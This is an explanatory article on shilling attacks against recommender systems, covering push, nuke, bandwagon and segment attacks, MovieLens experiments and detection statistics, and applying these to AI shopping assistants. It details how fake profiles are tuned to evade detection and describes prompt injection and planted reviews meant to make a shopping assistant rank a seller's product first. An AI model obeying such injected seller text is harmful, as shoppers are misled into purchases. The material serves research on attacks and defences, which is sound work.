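# Shilling attacks on recommender systems as a model for manipulating AI shopping assistants

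## How recommenders and AI shopping assistants judge a product

In a shilling attack, someone plants fake users, ratings or reviews to change what a recommender system recommends. A recommender system is software that predicts and lists items a person will like, such as films on a streaming service or books in an online shop. The attack is named after the shill, an accomplice who poses as a satisfied customer. It became possible online when shops began basing recommendations on other customers' ratings, because anyone who can open several accounts can submit several ratings. Researchers have measured such attacks since the early 2000s and found early on that small numbers of fake users were enough to change recommendations.

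AI shopping assistants are newer than recommenders and do a similar job. They are language models that find, compare and rank products for a shopper. Those that also act in a store, for instance by filling a cart or paying, are called agents. Amazon counted more than 250 million users of its assistant, Rufus, in 2025 and renamed it Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. According to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), US retail sites received 91% more visits through links from AI services on Cyber Monday 2026 than a year before. Those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits, up from 17% more often in 2025. Sellers once had a reason to plant ratings, and they now have the same reason to plant content that these assistants read. Chatbots have already included fake brands in their answers.

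### Predicting a rating from other people's ratings

Collaborative filtering recommends items based on other people's ratings, weighted by similarity of taste or of items. In its pure form, it uses no information about the product itself. The software stores the ratings in a large, mostly empty table, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and predicts the missing ratings.

The user-based form fills the cell by finding people with similar ratings. It compares the target user with every other user on the items both have rated, usually by Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two people's ratings rise and fall together and −1 when they move in opposite directions. It keeps the closest matches, known as neighbours, and averages their opinions of the item. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, a workshop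 paper from August 2005, kept the 20 nearest neighbours and dropped anyone whose similarity fell below 0.1. The prediction is then:

p(u,i) = r̄(u) + Σ [ sim(u,v) × ( r(v,i) − r̄(v) ) ] ÷ Σ |sim(u,v)|

Here p(u,i) is the predicted rating of item i for user u, r̄(u) is that user's average rating, r(v,i) is the rating neighbour v gave the item, and r̄(v) is the neighbour's own average. Both sums run over the neighbours. The formula starts with the user's average rating and adjusts it by how far the neighbours rated the item above or below their own averages, giving closer neighbours more weight. It uses averages because people use the scale differently. For example, a 4 from someone who nearly always gives 5s is a below-average rating for that person.

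Item-based collaborative filtering compares items instead of users. It subtracts each reader's average rating, then counts two books as similar if the same readers rate them alike. To predict Alice's rating of a new book, it averages her ratings of the most similar books, weighted by similarity. If she gave 5 to a book with similarity 0.8 and 2 to a book with similarity 0.2, the prediction is (5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 4.4. Other people's ratings affect the prediction only by determining how similar the books are.

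Both forms go back to the stored ratings whenever they make a prediction. Many later recommenders first train a model on the ratings and predict from that. The survey *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes several such designs, including matrix factorisation, which compresses the table of ratings into a small number of hidden factors. Fake users can corrupt these models too, by adding false ratings to the training data.

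### The parts of a fake user

A push attack is a shilling attack meant to promote an item, and a nuke attack is one meant to demote it. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, took both terms from earlier work by Michael O'Mahony and his colleagues. In both kinds of attack, the attacker creates attack profiles, each of which is the full set of ratings given by one fake user.

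The profile exists to deliver the target rating, which is normally the highest possible score in a push attack and a low one in a nuke attack. A fake user who has rated only the target shares no ratings with a shopper who hasn't rated it, so the similarity between them is undefined and the fake opinion has no weight. The profile's other ratings create that similarity. Some are for selected items, which the attacker picks for a particular effect. These may be bestsellers, because many real users have rated them, or the favourites of one audience. In an example from Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues' *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, a seller pushing a fantasy book gives top marks to *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*. The rest are filler ratings, which make the fake user resemble real ones. Attackers typically choose filler items at random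 and score them near the average.

Mobasher and colleagues divide the attacker's effort into knowledge (finding out how people rate things on the site) and execution (creating the accounts and entering the ratings). Adding ratings to a fake account takes little effort, but Williams (2006) points out in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems* that it looks suspicious, since no real customer has read every book in a shop. Adding accounts takes more effort, because the site can require some human work for each registration. The number of fake users, called the attack size, is therefore the key figure, and researchers often give it as a share of all users.

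### Alice and Eve

Mobasher and colleagues illustrate the attack with a bookshop where eight real customers rate books from 1 to 5. One of them, Alice, has rated four books 5, 2, 3 and 3. She has not rated Item6, Eve's book, and Eve wants the shop to recommend it to Alice.

A simple recommender might copy the opinion of the single nearest neighbour. Among the real customers, Alice's nearest neighbour is User6, whose ratings correlate with hers at 0.94. User6 gave Eve's book, Item6, a 2, so the predicted rating for Alice is 2 and the shop will not recommend the book. Eve now adds three fake customers who each give her book a 5 and whose correlations with Alice are 1.00, 0.89 and 0.93. The one with a correlation of 1.00 replaces User6 as nearest neighbour, so the predicted rating becomes 5. The prediction shift, which is the change an attack causes in the predicted rating of its target, is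 3 points here on a scale that spans only 4.

The full formula corrects for each person's average rating, which reduces Eve's gain from 3 points to 2.25. Alice's average is 3.25. User6's ratings average 3, so a 2 for Eve's book is one point below average, and the prediction without the attack is 3.25 − 1 = 2.25. The fake neighbour's four ratings (5, 3, 2 and 5) average 3.75, so its 5 for Eve's book is 1.25 above average, and the prediction after the attack is 3.25 + 1.25 = 4.5. A prediction of 4.5 is still high enough for the shop to recommend a book Alice would probably dislike.

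A perfect correlation is easier to get when two people have rated few of the same books. If they share only two, their correlation is always exactly 1 or −1, unless one of them gave both books the same score. Eve's best fake customer has rated only three books besides Eve's own. A profile with so few ratings can have a higher correlation with Alice than an honest reader who agrees with her imperfectly across more books.

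Consulting more neighbours may not stop the attack. In an earlier version of the example, with five fake customers, Burke and colleagues used the three nearest neighbours. Two of the three were fakes, and the shop still recommended the book. That shop is very small, and Williams describes his own versions of the example as greatly simplified, since real systems have far more users and consult more neighbours. With 20 neighbours, Eve has to place enough fakes among the 20 to outweigh the honest ones. How many accounts that takes on a real set of ratings has to be found by experiment.

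Williams also gives an example of a nuke attack, in which Eve tries to lower the predicted rating of a competitor's book. The real customer most similar to Alice gave the book a neutral 3. Eve's fake customers give it a 1, and Alice's predicted rating drops from 3 to 1. The attack is easy because even the most similar real customer correlates with Alice at only 0.33. People with unusual tastes have few close neighbours, so fake customers can more easily become their nearest ones.

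Eve has less control over an item-based recommender. She can write every rating in a fake customer's row, but the column for her book also contains real readers' ratings, which she cannot remove. She can, however, use fake customers to give top marks to both her own book, Item6, and Item1, a book popular with people like Alice. With enough such pairs, the two columns become more similar, and Alice's 5 for Item1 starts to count in favour of Item6.

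### How an AI shopping assistant reaches an answer

The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to use a language model in a recommender. The model can turn product descriptions or customer comments into features for a conventional recommender, or it can produce the recommendations itself from text. AI shopping assistants do the latter, and the companies that run them have publicly outlined the process.

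An AI shopping assistant first finds out what the shopper wants, without input from sellers. The shopper starts by asking for, say, a quiet cordless vacuum for a small flat. In the version that OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes, the assistant asks about budget and preferred features, and it may add what it remembers from past conversations.

The next step is retrieval, in which the system fetches candidate products and pages. Sellers openly write much of this material. Merchants send product feeds and promotions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), and data from shops on Shopify is included without any work by the merchant. Amazon's assistant draws on the store's own catalogue and on outside publications such as *Good Housekeeping*. A product's title and description are thus the first place where a seller can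 supply text to the model. Wang and colleagues treat the malicious rewording of item descriptions as a class of attack separate from fake accounts and fake reviews. As early as 2005, Burke and colleagues warned that recommenders relying on item descriptions would face the same trouble as search engines, whose results attracted pages stuffed with misleading keywords.

The assistant then reads what other people have written about the candidates. Amazon names customer reviews and community questions and answers as sources, alongside the listings. ChatGPT summarises reviews from public websites, and OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* cautions that the company does not verify them. ChatGPT also attaches short labels to some product pictures. According to the same help page, "Budget-friendly" may mean only that reviewers often mention good value, and the product need not be the cheapest. A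 claim that enough reviewers repeat can therefore become a label, and anyone who can post reviews can try to make that happen.

Attackers can also use web pages outside the store, such as buying guides, brand sites and forum threads. OpenAI trained its shopping model to favor trusted sites and avoid spammy ones. The model may treat users' posts on sites like Reddit as more trustworthy than paid marketing or reviews on the product page, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI ChatGPT Shopping Research Tool Asks You Questions First*. This is sensible if the posts come from ordinary users, but a seller can open a forum account about as easily as Eve opened hers.

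The model then puts the fetched candidates in order, a step called reranking. OpenAI says the main criterion is relevance to the request, and that the model may also weigh price, reviews and ease of use. The weight of each factor depends on the request, so price counts for more when a shopper gives a $30 budget. When several merchants sell the same product, ChatGPT also ranks the merchants, using factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or main seller.

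OpenAI gives no formula for how its shopping assistant judges a product. Anyone can calculate by hand how one more fake customer would change the recommendations at Alice's bookshop, but to learn how one more fake review affects an assistant, researchers have to run the model with and without the review and compare the answers.

Text that a seller published long ago could also, in principle, influence an assistant through its training data. OpenAI lists, among the factors that shape ChatGPT's choice of products, the responses it generates before looking at any new search results, which reflect what the model learned in training. Nguyen and colleagues make the same distinction for recommenders, between poisoning the data a system learns from and altering the input it receives when it makes a recommendation. An assistant that fetches fresh reviews for every question is more like the old neighbour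 methods in this respect than the later trained recommenders, because newly planted material can take effect without retraining.

The assistant's final answer typically presents a few products with their differences and trade-offs, and sometimes the assistant also makes the purchase. OpenAI pulled back from handling purchases in March 2026, when it let merchants use their own checkouts because its built-in one had proved too inflexible. Amazon's assistant can buy an item once the price falls to a level the customer has set, charging the default payment method and allowing 24 hours to cancel. It can also buy from some other merchants' sites. As assistants take over more of the shopping, shoppers have fewer chances to read the reviews themselves and notice something odd.

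### Planted evidence and prompt injection

A seller who can write text that the model reads can manipulate it in two ways. One is planted evidence, which is false reviews or pages that contain no instructions and look like ordinary product information, such as a made-up customer's praise for a vacuum's battery. The other is prompt injection, which is text that gives the model instructions, such as to rank a certain product first whatever the shopper asked for.

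Shilling research models only planted evidence. A rating is a number between 1 and 5, so it can be insincere but cannot contain an order. Eve's attack succeeded while the recommender worked exactly as its designers intended, finding the customer most like Alice and relying on that customer's opinion. Prompt injection works because a language model receives the shopper's request and the seller's text as words in the same stream, and can treat an order in the seller's text as one it should follow. Collaborative filtering does not have this weakness.

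This difference affects how developers can defend against each attack. An order addressed to a machine does not belong in a vacuum cleaner review, whoever wrote it, so a developer can look for such orders or train the model to ignore them. But honest reviews often praise a product's battery, and a good fake may match one of them word for word. Detecting the fake therefore takes information from outside the text, such as who wrote it, what else that account has posted, or how long the battery really lasts.

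Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the writing or placing of web content so that AI answers mention a product. It includes clear, accurate product pages as well as invented rankings on sites that a seller secretly controls. Invented rankings are planted evidence, but a truthful page that a seller has tuned to rank well with a model is hard to classify. It may move the product up the list even though it contains no instructions to the model and no false claims.

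### The two systems side by side

| | Collaborative filtering | AI shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who contributes data | Users of the site, through their ratings | Merchants, reviewers, publishers, forum users, and anyone else with a web page the assistant may fetch |
| What weights it | A formula: similarity between users or between items | The model's judgement of relevance, price, reviews and sources, with no public formula |
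| What the output is | A predicted rating and a ranked list | A few products with reasons, sometimes a purchase |
| Who can see the contributors' accounts | The operator, including each account's full rating history | The site that hosts the reviews or posts; an outside assistant generally gets only the published text |

Amazon doesn't fit neatly into either column of the last row, because it runs both the assistant and the store where the reviewers have their accounts. ChatGPT reads reviews on public websites, so it is in a weaker position than the bookshop, which could compare Eve's three fake customers and notice that they had all given the same book a 5.

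Sellers' motives have barely changed since 2005, and fake reviews are still one of their tools. But the way systems weigh evidence has changed a great deal, and so has what they can see about the people who supply it. Which findings from two decades of shilling research predict how sellers will try to bias AI shopping assistants, and which defences still work when the software reads text instead of adding up ratings?

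## Pushing and burying films on MovieLens

MovieLens is a website that predicts how its members will rate films they haven't seen and recommends the ones they should like best. GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, runs the site, and researchers elsewhere often test recommenders on its data. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) used a copy of the site's ratings to measure how much a few dozen fake users could change its recommendations.

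Sellers were already inventing or buying praise elsewhere, which gave Lam and Riedl reason to study shilling. Sony Pictures admitted in June 2001 that it had promoted new films with quotes from critics who did not exist, and some eBay traders bought good feedback from other members. One long-standing MovieLens member was convinced that people were shilling new films there too. Lam and Riedl looked hard for signs of this and found none, so all their results come from simulated attacks on stored ratings.

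Michael O'Mahony and his colleagues had started this line of research. In *Promoting Recommendations* (2002), O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre complained that researchers comparing recommenders had ignored whether a system still predicts well after someone tampers with its data. In a longer 2004 paper, *Collaborative Recommendation: A Robustness Analysis*, O'Mahony's group modelled the damage mathematically and showed by experiment that fake users could raise or lower an item's predicted ratings. Each fake user copied all of a real user's ratings and added a biased rating for the target item.

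An outsider would rarely have the data to do that, so Lam and Riedl gave their attacker much less information. They attacked an item-based recommender as well as a user-based one, and counted how often the attacked films appeared in people's recommendation lists.

### Designing the fake users

The data set held 999,799 ratings, from 1 to 5, by 7,463 users of 3,404 films. Lam and Riedl chose 22 target films, ranging from a future release with no ratings to a film with 2,654. The films' average ratings ran from 1.72 to 4.49. Each experiment used 25, 50 or 100 fake users, equal to 0.3%, 0.7% or 1.3% of the number of real users. The fake users gave all 22 targets a 5 (a push attack) or a 1 (a nuke attack).

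The attacks differ in their filler ratings. In a random attack, the filler ratings vary around 3.6, the average of all ratings on the site, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The attacker needs only a rough idea of how generously the site's users rate films. In an average attack, the filler ratings vary around each film's own average, so a fake user tends to like the films that most people like. This attack requires more knowledge, but MovieLens showed its members the average for each film, and the Internet Movie Database published similar figures.

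Lam and Riedl had every fake user rate every film, because well-tuned recommenders discount a similarity that rests on little evidence. If two people had rated only n films in common, and n was below 50, the user-based recommender multiplied their correlation by n/50. A perfect correlation over three films then counted as only 0.06. This discount removes the advantage that Eve's short profiles had in the small bookshop. A fake user who has rated every film shares all of a real member's films, so their correlation is discounted as little as possible.

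The attack size is therefore a little misleading. A hundred fake users equaled only 1.3% of the real users, but they added 340,400 ratings, a quarter of all the ratings the recommender then held. Lam and Riedl did not try to hide the attack and acknowledge that an operator could easily spot accounts with so many ratings, so they measured the damage an attack does when nobody checks for such accounts.

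The user-based recommender worked as described for Alice's bookshop, with 20 neighbours and a minimum similarity of 0.1. The item-based one used the 20 most similar films that the member had rated. Combining two recommenders, two kinds of filler, two goals and three attack sizes gave 24 experiments.

### Measuring an attack

Lam and Riedl average the prediction shift over all users and all target films, treating shifts in the direction the attacker wants as positive. A nuke attack that lowers predictions by one point has a prediction shift of 1, and a negative shift means the attack backfired.

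This measure counts every point of change equally, which is a weakness if the site shows people a list. Raising a film from 2 to 3 does little for its producer because neither figure would get it recommended, whereas raising it from 4 to 5 probably puts it near the top.

Lam and Riedl therefore introduced expected top-N occupancy, the average number of target films among the first N recommendations on a user's list. They set N at 40 after examining 137,991 searches on MovieLens, half of which ended within the first 40 films.

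The occupancy is called "expected" because films can tie for places on the list. Suppose a list has room for five films, one target is in second place, and another target is tied with two other films for the last two places. The target in second place counts as 1. The tied target has a two-in-three chance of appearing, so it counts as 0.67, and the expected occupancy is 1.67.

A related measure, hit ratio, is the share of users whose top-N list includes a given target. Mobasher and colleagues used it in their 2005 experiments. Dividing Lam and Riedl's occupancy by 22, the number of target films, gives the average hit ratio for a list of 40.

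### What 100 fake users achieved

The table below shows Lam and Riedl's results for the largest attacks. The last column is the change in the recommender's average error over all films.

| Recommender | Goal | Filler | Prediction shift | Change in top-40 occupancy | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Push | Random | 0.83 | +1,649% | +0.009 |
| User-based | Push | Average | 1.30 | +1,918% | +0.019 |
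| User-based | Nuke | Random | 0.76 | −32% | +0.010 |
| User-based | Nuke | Average | 0.96 | −75% | +0.023 |
| Item-based | Push | Random | 0.07 | +229% | +0.004 |
| Item-based | Push | Average | 0.47 | +117% | +0.010 |
| Item-based | Nuke | Random | −0.09 | +333% | +0.004 |
| Item-based | Nuke | Average | 0.36 | −71% | +0.014 |

The average push attack on the user-based recommender was the most damaging. Its prediction shift of 1.30 would take a film from 3.6, the typical rating on the site, to 4.9. The attack moved 48% of the predictions for the target films to 5.

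The effect on the lists was larger still. Before the attack, the average user's top 40 contained 0.57 target films. That number rose by 1,918%, to about 11.5 (0.57 + 19.18 × 0.57), so the attacker's chosen films filled more than a quarter of the list. The average chance that any one of the 22 targets would appear on a user's list rose from under 3% to about 52%.

The first 25 average-type fake accounts produced most of the gain, with a prediction shift of 1.03 and a 1,286% increase in occupancy. Using 100 accounts raised the shift by only another quarter of a point. A seller who has to pay for each account would probably stop well short of 100.

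One of the paper's internal reviewers suspected that the user-based recommender was vulnerable because it used only 20 neighbours, which a few fake users could easily displace. Lam and Riedl repeated some of the experiments with 500 neighbours. The results hardly changed, and the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to attack overall.

The item-based recommender was much harder to manipulate. The same 100 average-type fake profiles shifted its predictions by 0.47 and raised occupancy by 117%, from 0.24 to 0.52 target films per list. Lam and Riedl had already noticed that this method rarely predicts very high or very low ratings. It averages the user's own ratings of similar films, so to get a prediction of 5, an attacker would have to make the target similar only to films that user had rated 5.

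On this recommender, an attack could look stronger by one measure and weaker by the other. The random push attack barely moved the predictions (0.07 points) but increased occupancy by 229%, about twice as much as the average attack did. As the number of average-type fakes went from 25 to 50 to 100, the prediction shift kept growing, but the gain in occupancy fell from 158% to 154% to 117%. These percentages start from a very low base, so they amount to differences of a fraction of a film per list. Lam and Riedl describe the evidence on this mismatch as mixed, and advise operators who show lists to measure the effect on the lists.

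The item-based recommender protected its users less against nuke attacks than the push results would suggest. The average nuke cut occupancy by 75% on the user-based recommender and by 71% on the item-based one, even though it shifted the item-based predictions by only 0.36 points. A film needs a very high prediction to make the top 40 out of 3,404, so a small drop is enough to remove it, even if the prediction is still favorable.

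Random nukes were much less reliable. Against the user-based recommender, 25 fakes reduced occupancy by 39%, but 100 fakes reduced it by only 32%. Against the item-based recommender, the nukes increased occupancy, and more fakes increased it further. A hundred fake users who all gave the target films a 1 raised occupancy by 333%, from 0.24 films per list to about one. That helped the targets more than any push attack on the same recommender. Lam and Riedl were unsure why. In small examples, they found that an attack that lowers an item's prediction for some users can raise it for others, and they suggest that something similar happened here.

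### Why overall accuracy hardly changed

Operators usually judge a recommender by its mean absolute error, the average gap between the ratings it predicts and the ratings people give. Lam and Riedl measured this error before and after each attack by holding back a fifth of the ratings at a time and predicting them from the rest. None of the 24 attacks raised it by more than 0.023 points on the five-point scale.

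The attack barely changes the average error because the 22 target films had only 10,010 ratings, about 1% of the total. Even if every prediction for those films became 1.3 points worse, the average error over all films would rise by only 0.013. An operator who watched only this average would have little reason to suspect that the attacker now filled a quarter of every list.

Users might not notice either. In an earlier experiment that Lam and Riedl cite, Cosley and colleagues found that people could detect predictions off by a full point, more than 40 times the largest change here. MovieLens also rounded displayed predictions to the nearest half point.

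Still, Lam and Riedl concluded that they had too little evidence to accept or reject the idea that accuracy checks cannot detect shilling. Some of the changes in the error were as large as the improvements that researchers in this field report as significant, so a sharp jump could reveal a crude attack. Lam and Riedl advised operators to watch such figures "but worry anyway".

Cosley and colleagues also found that people's ratings move towards the prediction they see, even when someone has manipulated it. Honest users may therefore pass on part of the attacker's opinion to others through their own ratings. This could also make the attack harder to measure, because a false prediction looks more accurate once people have adjusted their ratings to it.

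### Which films were easiest to push

Lam and Riedl expected a film's exposure to depend on the number of ratings it had, their average, and their spread. They compared the 22 targets on each.

The number of ratings a film had mattered most for the recommendation lists. When 100 average-type fake profiles pushed the target films on the user-based recommender, the number of ratings accounted for 87% of the variation between films in how much their presence in the top 40 changed. Little-known films were easier to push into the top 40. This pattern did not hold for the item-based recommender, and the number of ratings had little to do with prediction shift on either recommender.

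This may be because the user-based method chooses as neighbours the 20 most similar people who have rated the film. One target had only 7 ratings, so at most 7 neighbours could be honest, and fakes could fill the other 13 places. A film with 2,654 ratings has plenty of honest candidates, and a fake user has to be more similar to the member than they are. Ten of the 22 targets had fewer than 50 ratings, which probably contributed to the very large average effect. A studio pushing a film with thousands of ratings should expect a smaller effect.

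A film's average rating was related to its prediction shift on both recommenders, and in one item-based test it accounted for 85% of the variation between films. It was not related to changes in occupancy. The spread of a film's ratings was not related to either measure, although Lam and Riedl had expected films that divide opinion to be easier to manipulate. These figures are rough because they come from only 22 films.

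The result for little-known films matters commercially because every new product starts with no ratings, which is when its seller most wants people to see it. Lam and Riedl recommend that operators get a new item's first ratings from sources they trust, such as professional critics, reliable volunteers or automated raters the site controls.

### Attacks designed for item-based recommenders

Lam and Riedl mainly advised operators to prefer item-based recommenders, which were often as accurate as user-based ones and looked safer. But they pointed out that every attack so far had been meant to promote an item to everybody. They suspected that an attack on a chosen group of users would be more effective, easier to design and harder to detect.

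Mobasher and colleagues tested this the following year on a smaller MovieLens data set, with 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. They pushed 50 films and averaged the results over a sample of users. The average attack again affected the item-based recommender much less than the user-based one.

The next test was a bandwagon attack, in which each fake user gives top marks to the target and a few bestsellers and rates some other items at random. The attacker needs no data from the site, since anyone can look up which films or books are popular. Against user-based recommenders, this attack was about as strong as the average attack. Against the item-based recommender, it was slightly weaker, and neither attack had much effect.

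The formula for the similarity of two items shows what these attacks lack:

sim(i,j) = Σ [ ( r(u,i) − r̄(u) ) × ( r(u,j) − r̄(u) ) ] ÷ [ √Σ ( r(u,i) − r̄(u) )² × √Σ ( r(u,j) − r̄(u) )² ]

Here i and j are two films, r is again a rating and r̄ a user's average rating, and the sums run over users. A user makes two films more similar by rating both far above, or both far below, that user's average.

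In an average attack, a fake user whose ratings average 3.6 might give the target a 5, which is 1.4 above that average, and *Jaws* a 3.8, which is 0.2 above. The product, 0.28, is what the fake user adds to the formula's numerator for that pair of films. The product is small because an average attack gives most films a rating close to the fake user's own average. Burke and colleagues explained in January 2005 that an attacker who wants to manipulate an item-based recommender has to vary the ratings, giving high marks to the films that should become similar to the target and different marks to the rest.

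In their first design, the fake profiles gave the top rating to the target and to one particular user's favourite items. In their version of the bookshop, five fake profiles raised the similarity between Eve's book and Alice's favourite from −0.78 to 0.77. The attack works against both kinds of recommender, but Mobasher and colleagues treat it as impractical because the attacker has to know what each victim likes and build a new set of fake profiles for each one.

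Their practical version is the segment attack, which uses an audience's favourites instead of one person's. Each fake user gives a 5 to the target and to a few items that the audience is known to love, and a 1 to other items. If a fake user gives a 5 to the target and three horror films and a 1 to ten other films, its average rating is 2.14, so the target and the horror films are each 2.86 above average. Multiplying the target's difference from the average by a horror film's gives about 8.2, compared with 0.28 for the average-type fake. The ten other films are below average, which makes them less similar to the target. The recommender then treats the horror films as similar to the target and predicts that anyone who gave them a 5 will rate the target highly.

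In the main test, the audience was users who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of five films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. The researchers had picked the films from public lists of popular horror films and thrillers, as an attacker could. For every combination of three films that at least 50 users liked, they measured the effect on 50 of those users, chosen at random.

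The attack had some effect on users in general and a much larger one on the targeted segment. Among horror fans, an attack size of 1%, or about nine fake users, produced a far higher hit ratio and a larger prediction shift than the average attack. Mobasher and colleagues report these effects mainly as graphs. They found the same pattern among fans of Harrison Ford's films.

They also varied how narrowly they defined the audience. The effect was strongest among users who liked three of the horror films, still strong among those who liked two, and weaker among those who liked only one. An attacker therefore does not need precise knowledge of the audience.

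Someone selling a horror film loses nothing by reaching only horror fans, and it may even be safer. Lam and Riedl give the example that it would arouse suspicion if a heavy metal album suddenly appeared among a classical music lover's recommendations.

The attacks require very different amounts of information:

| Attack | What each fake user rates | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Copied profiles | Everything a real user rated, plus the target | Real users' complete ratings |
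| Random | Other items, around the site's overall average | Roughly how generous ratings on the site are |
| Average | Other items, around each item's own average | The average rating of every item rated |
| Bandwagon | A few bestsellers at the top mark, others at random | Which items are popular |
| Favourite item | One person's favourites at the top mark | What that person likes |
| Segment | One audience's favourites at the top mark, others at the lowest | A few items that the audience likes |

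The bandwagon and segment attacks need only public knowledge, so a site cannot stop them by hiding its average ratings. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, also found in experiments that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the domain. Burke and colleagues describe a probing attack, in which the attacker makes a series of small attempts to learn how a recommender works before launching a large one.

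Helping one product and hurting its rivals at the same time is harder. Burke and colleagues considered an attacker who wants her fantasy book to appear on a list without the competing fantasy books. If her fake users rate those competitors low, the fake users no longer resemble real fantasy readers, who like at least some of the books, and so lose their influence over the people she wants to reach. She could run a separate nuke attack against each competitor, but that soon takes a lot of effort in a crowded genre.

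*Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), a longer study by Mobasher's group, found that item-based recommenders, which had been considered safe, were highly vulnerable to particular attacks, as were user-based ones. Lam and Riedl's measurements were sound, but they had tested the item-based recommender only against attacks that suited the user-based one. Any system that has withstood only the attacks people happened to try may likewise be vulnerable to others.

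### Later attacks

Researchers still use these attacks and measures. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates the fake users with a language model and compares the results with those of the random, average and bandwagon attacks. It measures prediction shift and the hit ratio for lists of 10. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) also measures success by the share of genuine users whose lists include the target.

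Attackers may now need fewer accounts than Lam and Riedl's did. *IndirectAD* (2025) tested an attack on four public data sets and three recommenders, and reports that it increased target items' exposure with fake users equal to as little as 0.05% of the total. That would be about four accounts on a site with 7,463 users. The attack uses a second item to link the target to the people it should reach, much as the segment attack uses well-known horror films.

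Some of this work now covers systems that use language models. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) considers a seller who opens a few fake accounts on a recommender built on a language model. The seller cannot see the model or its instructions, and sees only some of the customer data, since many Amazon customers never review what they buy. *The Like Trap* (2026) applies poisoning to AI agents that rely on a recommender that judges similarity by likes. In both, the attacker still uses false ratings, likes or purchases.

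An AI shopping assistant has no table of ratings and no fixed number of neighbours, so the MovieLens figures cannot carry over directly, though the patterns might.

### Predictions for AI shopping assistants

If planted evidence affects assistants in the way that fake ratings affect recommenders, then:

1. More fake reviews or pages should generally move an assistant's answer further, although the first few should do most of the work.
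2. New and little-known products should be the easiest to promote, because there is little honest evidence to outweigh the false kind.
3. Planted evidence aimed at one type of request, such as a quiet vacuum for a small flat, should work better than general praise aimed at every shopper.
4. Promoting a product and burying a rival should differ in difficulty, and a method that does one well may fail or backfire at the other.
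5. An assistant's average score over many products should hardly change even when its answers about the attacked product are badly wrong.

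## Spotting fake accounts by their statistics

Lam and Riedl's fake users rated every film on MovieLens, while the average real member had rated 134, so counting ratings would have exposed them. Other attackers will be more careful, so researchers have looked for signs that are harder to hide. Their detection statistics are meant to measure the traces left by the extreme rating for the target and by the effort to resemble many real users.

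### Disagreement, similarity and length

In 2005 Paul-Alexandru Chirita, Wolfgang Nejdl and Cristian Zamfir used a statistic called rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA) to look for random and bandwagon attacks. It is high for accounts that disagree with everyone else, especially about items that few people have rated. The survey by Sundar, Li and colleagues (2020), *Understanding Shilling Attacks and Their Detection Traits*, gives the formula as:

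RDMA(u) = (1 ÷ N(u)) × Σ [ |r(u,i) − r̄(i)| ÷ NR(i) ]

Here N(u) is the number of items user u has rated, r̄(i) is the average rating of item i, and NR(i) is the number of ratings item i has. The sum runs over the items u has rated. Dividing by NR(i) gives more weight to items with few ratings, where a single fake rating has the most effect.

The made-up ratings below compare a real reader with a fake one who is pushing book E. The averages and counts include the two readers' own ratings.

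| Book | Average | Number of ratings | Real reader | Real reader's deviation ÷ count | Fake reader | Fake reader's deviation ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 500 | 5 | 0.8 ÷ 500 = 0.0016 | 4 | 0.2 ÷ 500 = 0.0004 |
| B | 3.8 | 200 | 3 | 0.8 ÷ 200 = 0.0040 | 4 | 0.2 ÷ 200 = 0.0010 |
| C | 3.5 | 100 | 4 | 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.0050 | 4 | 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.0050 |
| D | 3.0 | 40 | 2 | 1.0 ÷ 40 = 0.0250 | none | |
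| E (target) | 2.4 | 10 | none | | 5 | 2.6 ÷ 10 = 0.2600 |
| RDMA | | | | 0.0356 ÷ 4 = 0.0089 | | 0.2664 ÷ 4 = 0.0666 |

The fake reader's RDMA is more than seven times the real reader's, and nearly all of it comes from book E. On the filler books, the fake reader's ratings are closer to the averages than the real reader's are.

An attacker can lower the RDMA by adding filler. In a profile of 100 books, the same rating of book E would add only 0.0026 to the score. A large attack is also harder to detect, because the fake ratings change the average they are compared with. If 49 more fake readers give book E a 5 and use other books as filler, the book has 59 ratings averaging 4.56. The first fake reader's 5 is then only 0.44 above average, and that reader's RDMA falls to 0.0035, well below the real reader's.

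The shop could still notice 49 top ratings arriving for a book that had ten. Some detectors watch for such bursts. According to *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023), they assume that the attacker adds the fake users within a short time. Researchers tested one of these methods only on items with at least 500 ratings, which excludes the new products that are easiest to push.

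Chirita and his colleagues combined RDMA with a measure of similarity called DegSim, the average similarity between an account and its k nearest neighbours:

DegSim(u) = (1 ÷ k) × Σ sim(u,v)

The sum runs over the neighbours v. A fake user's ratings in an average attack correlate well with those of many accounts, including other fakes that the attacker built the same way. The attacker can't reduce this similarity without losing influence over a neighbour-based recommender. However, honest people with mainstream taste can also score high on this measure.

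Another statistic, LengthVar, measures how far the number of ratings in a profile is from the average:

LengthVar(u) = |N(u) − n̄| ÷ Σ (N(k) − n̄)²

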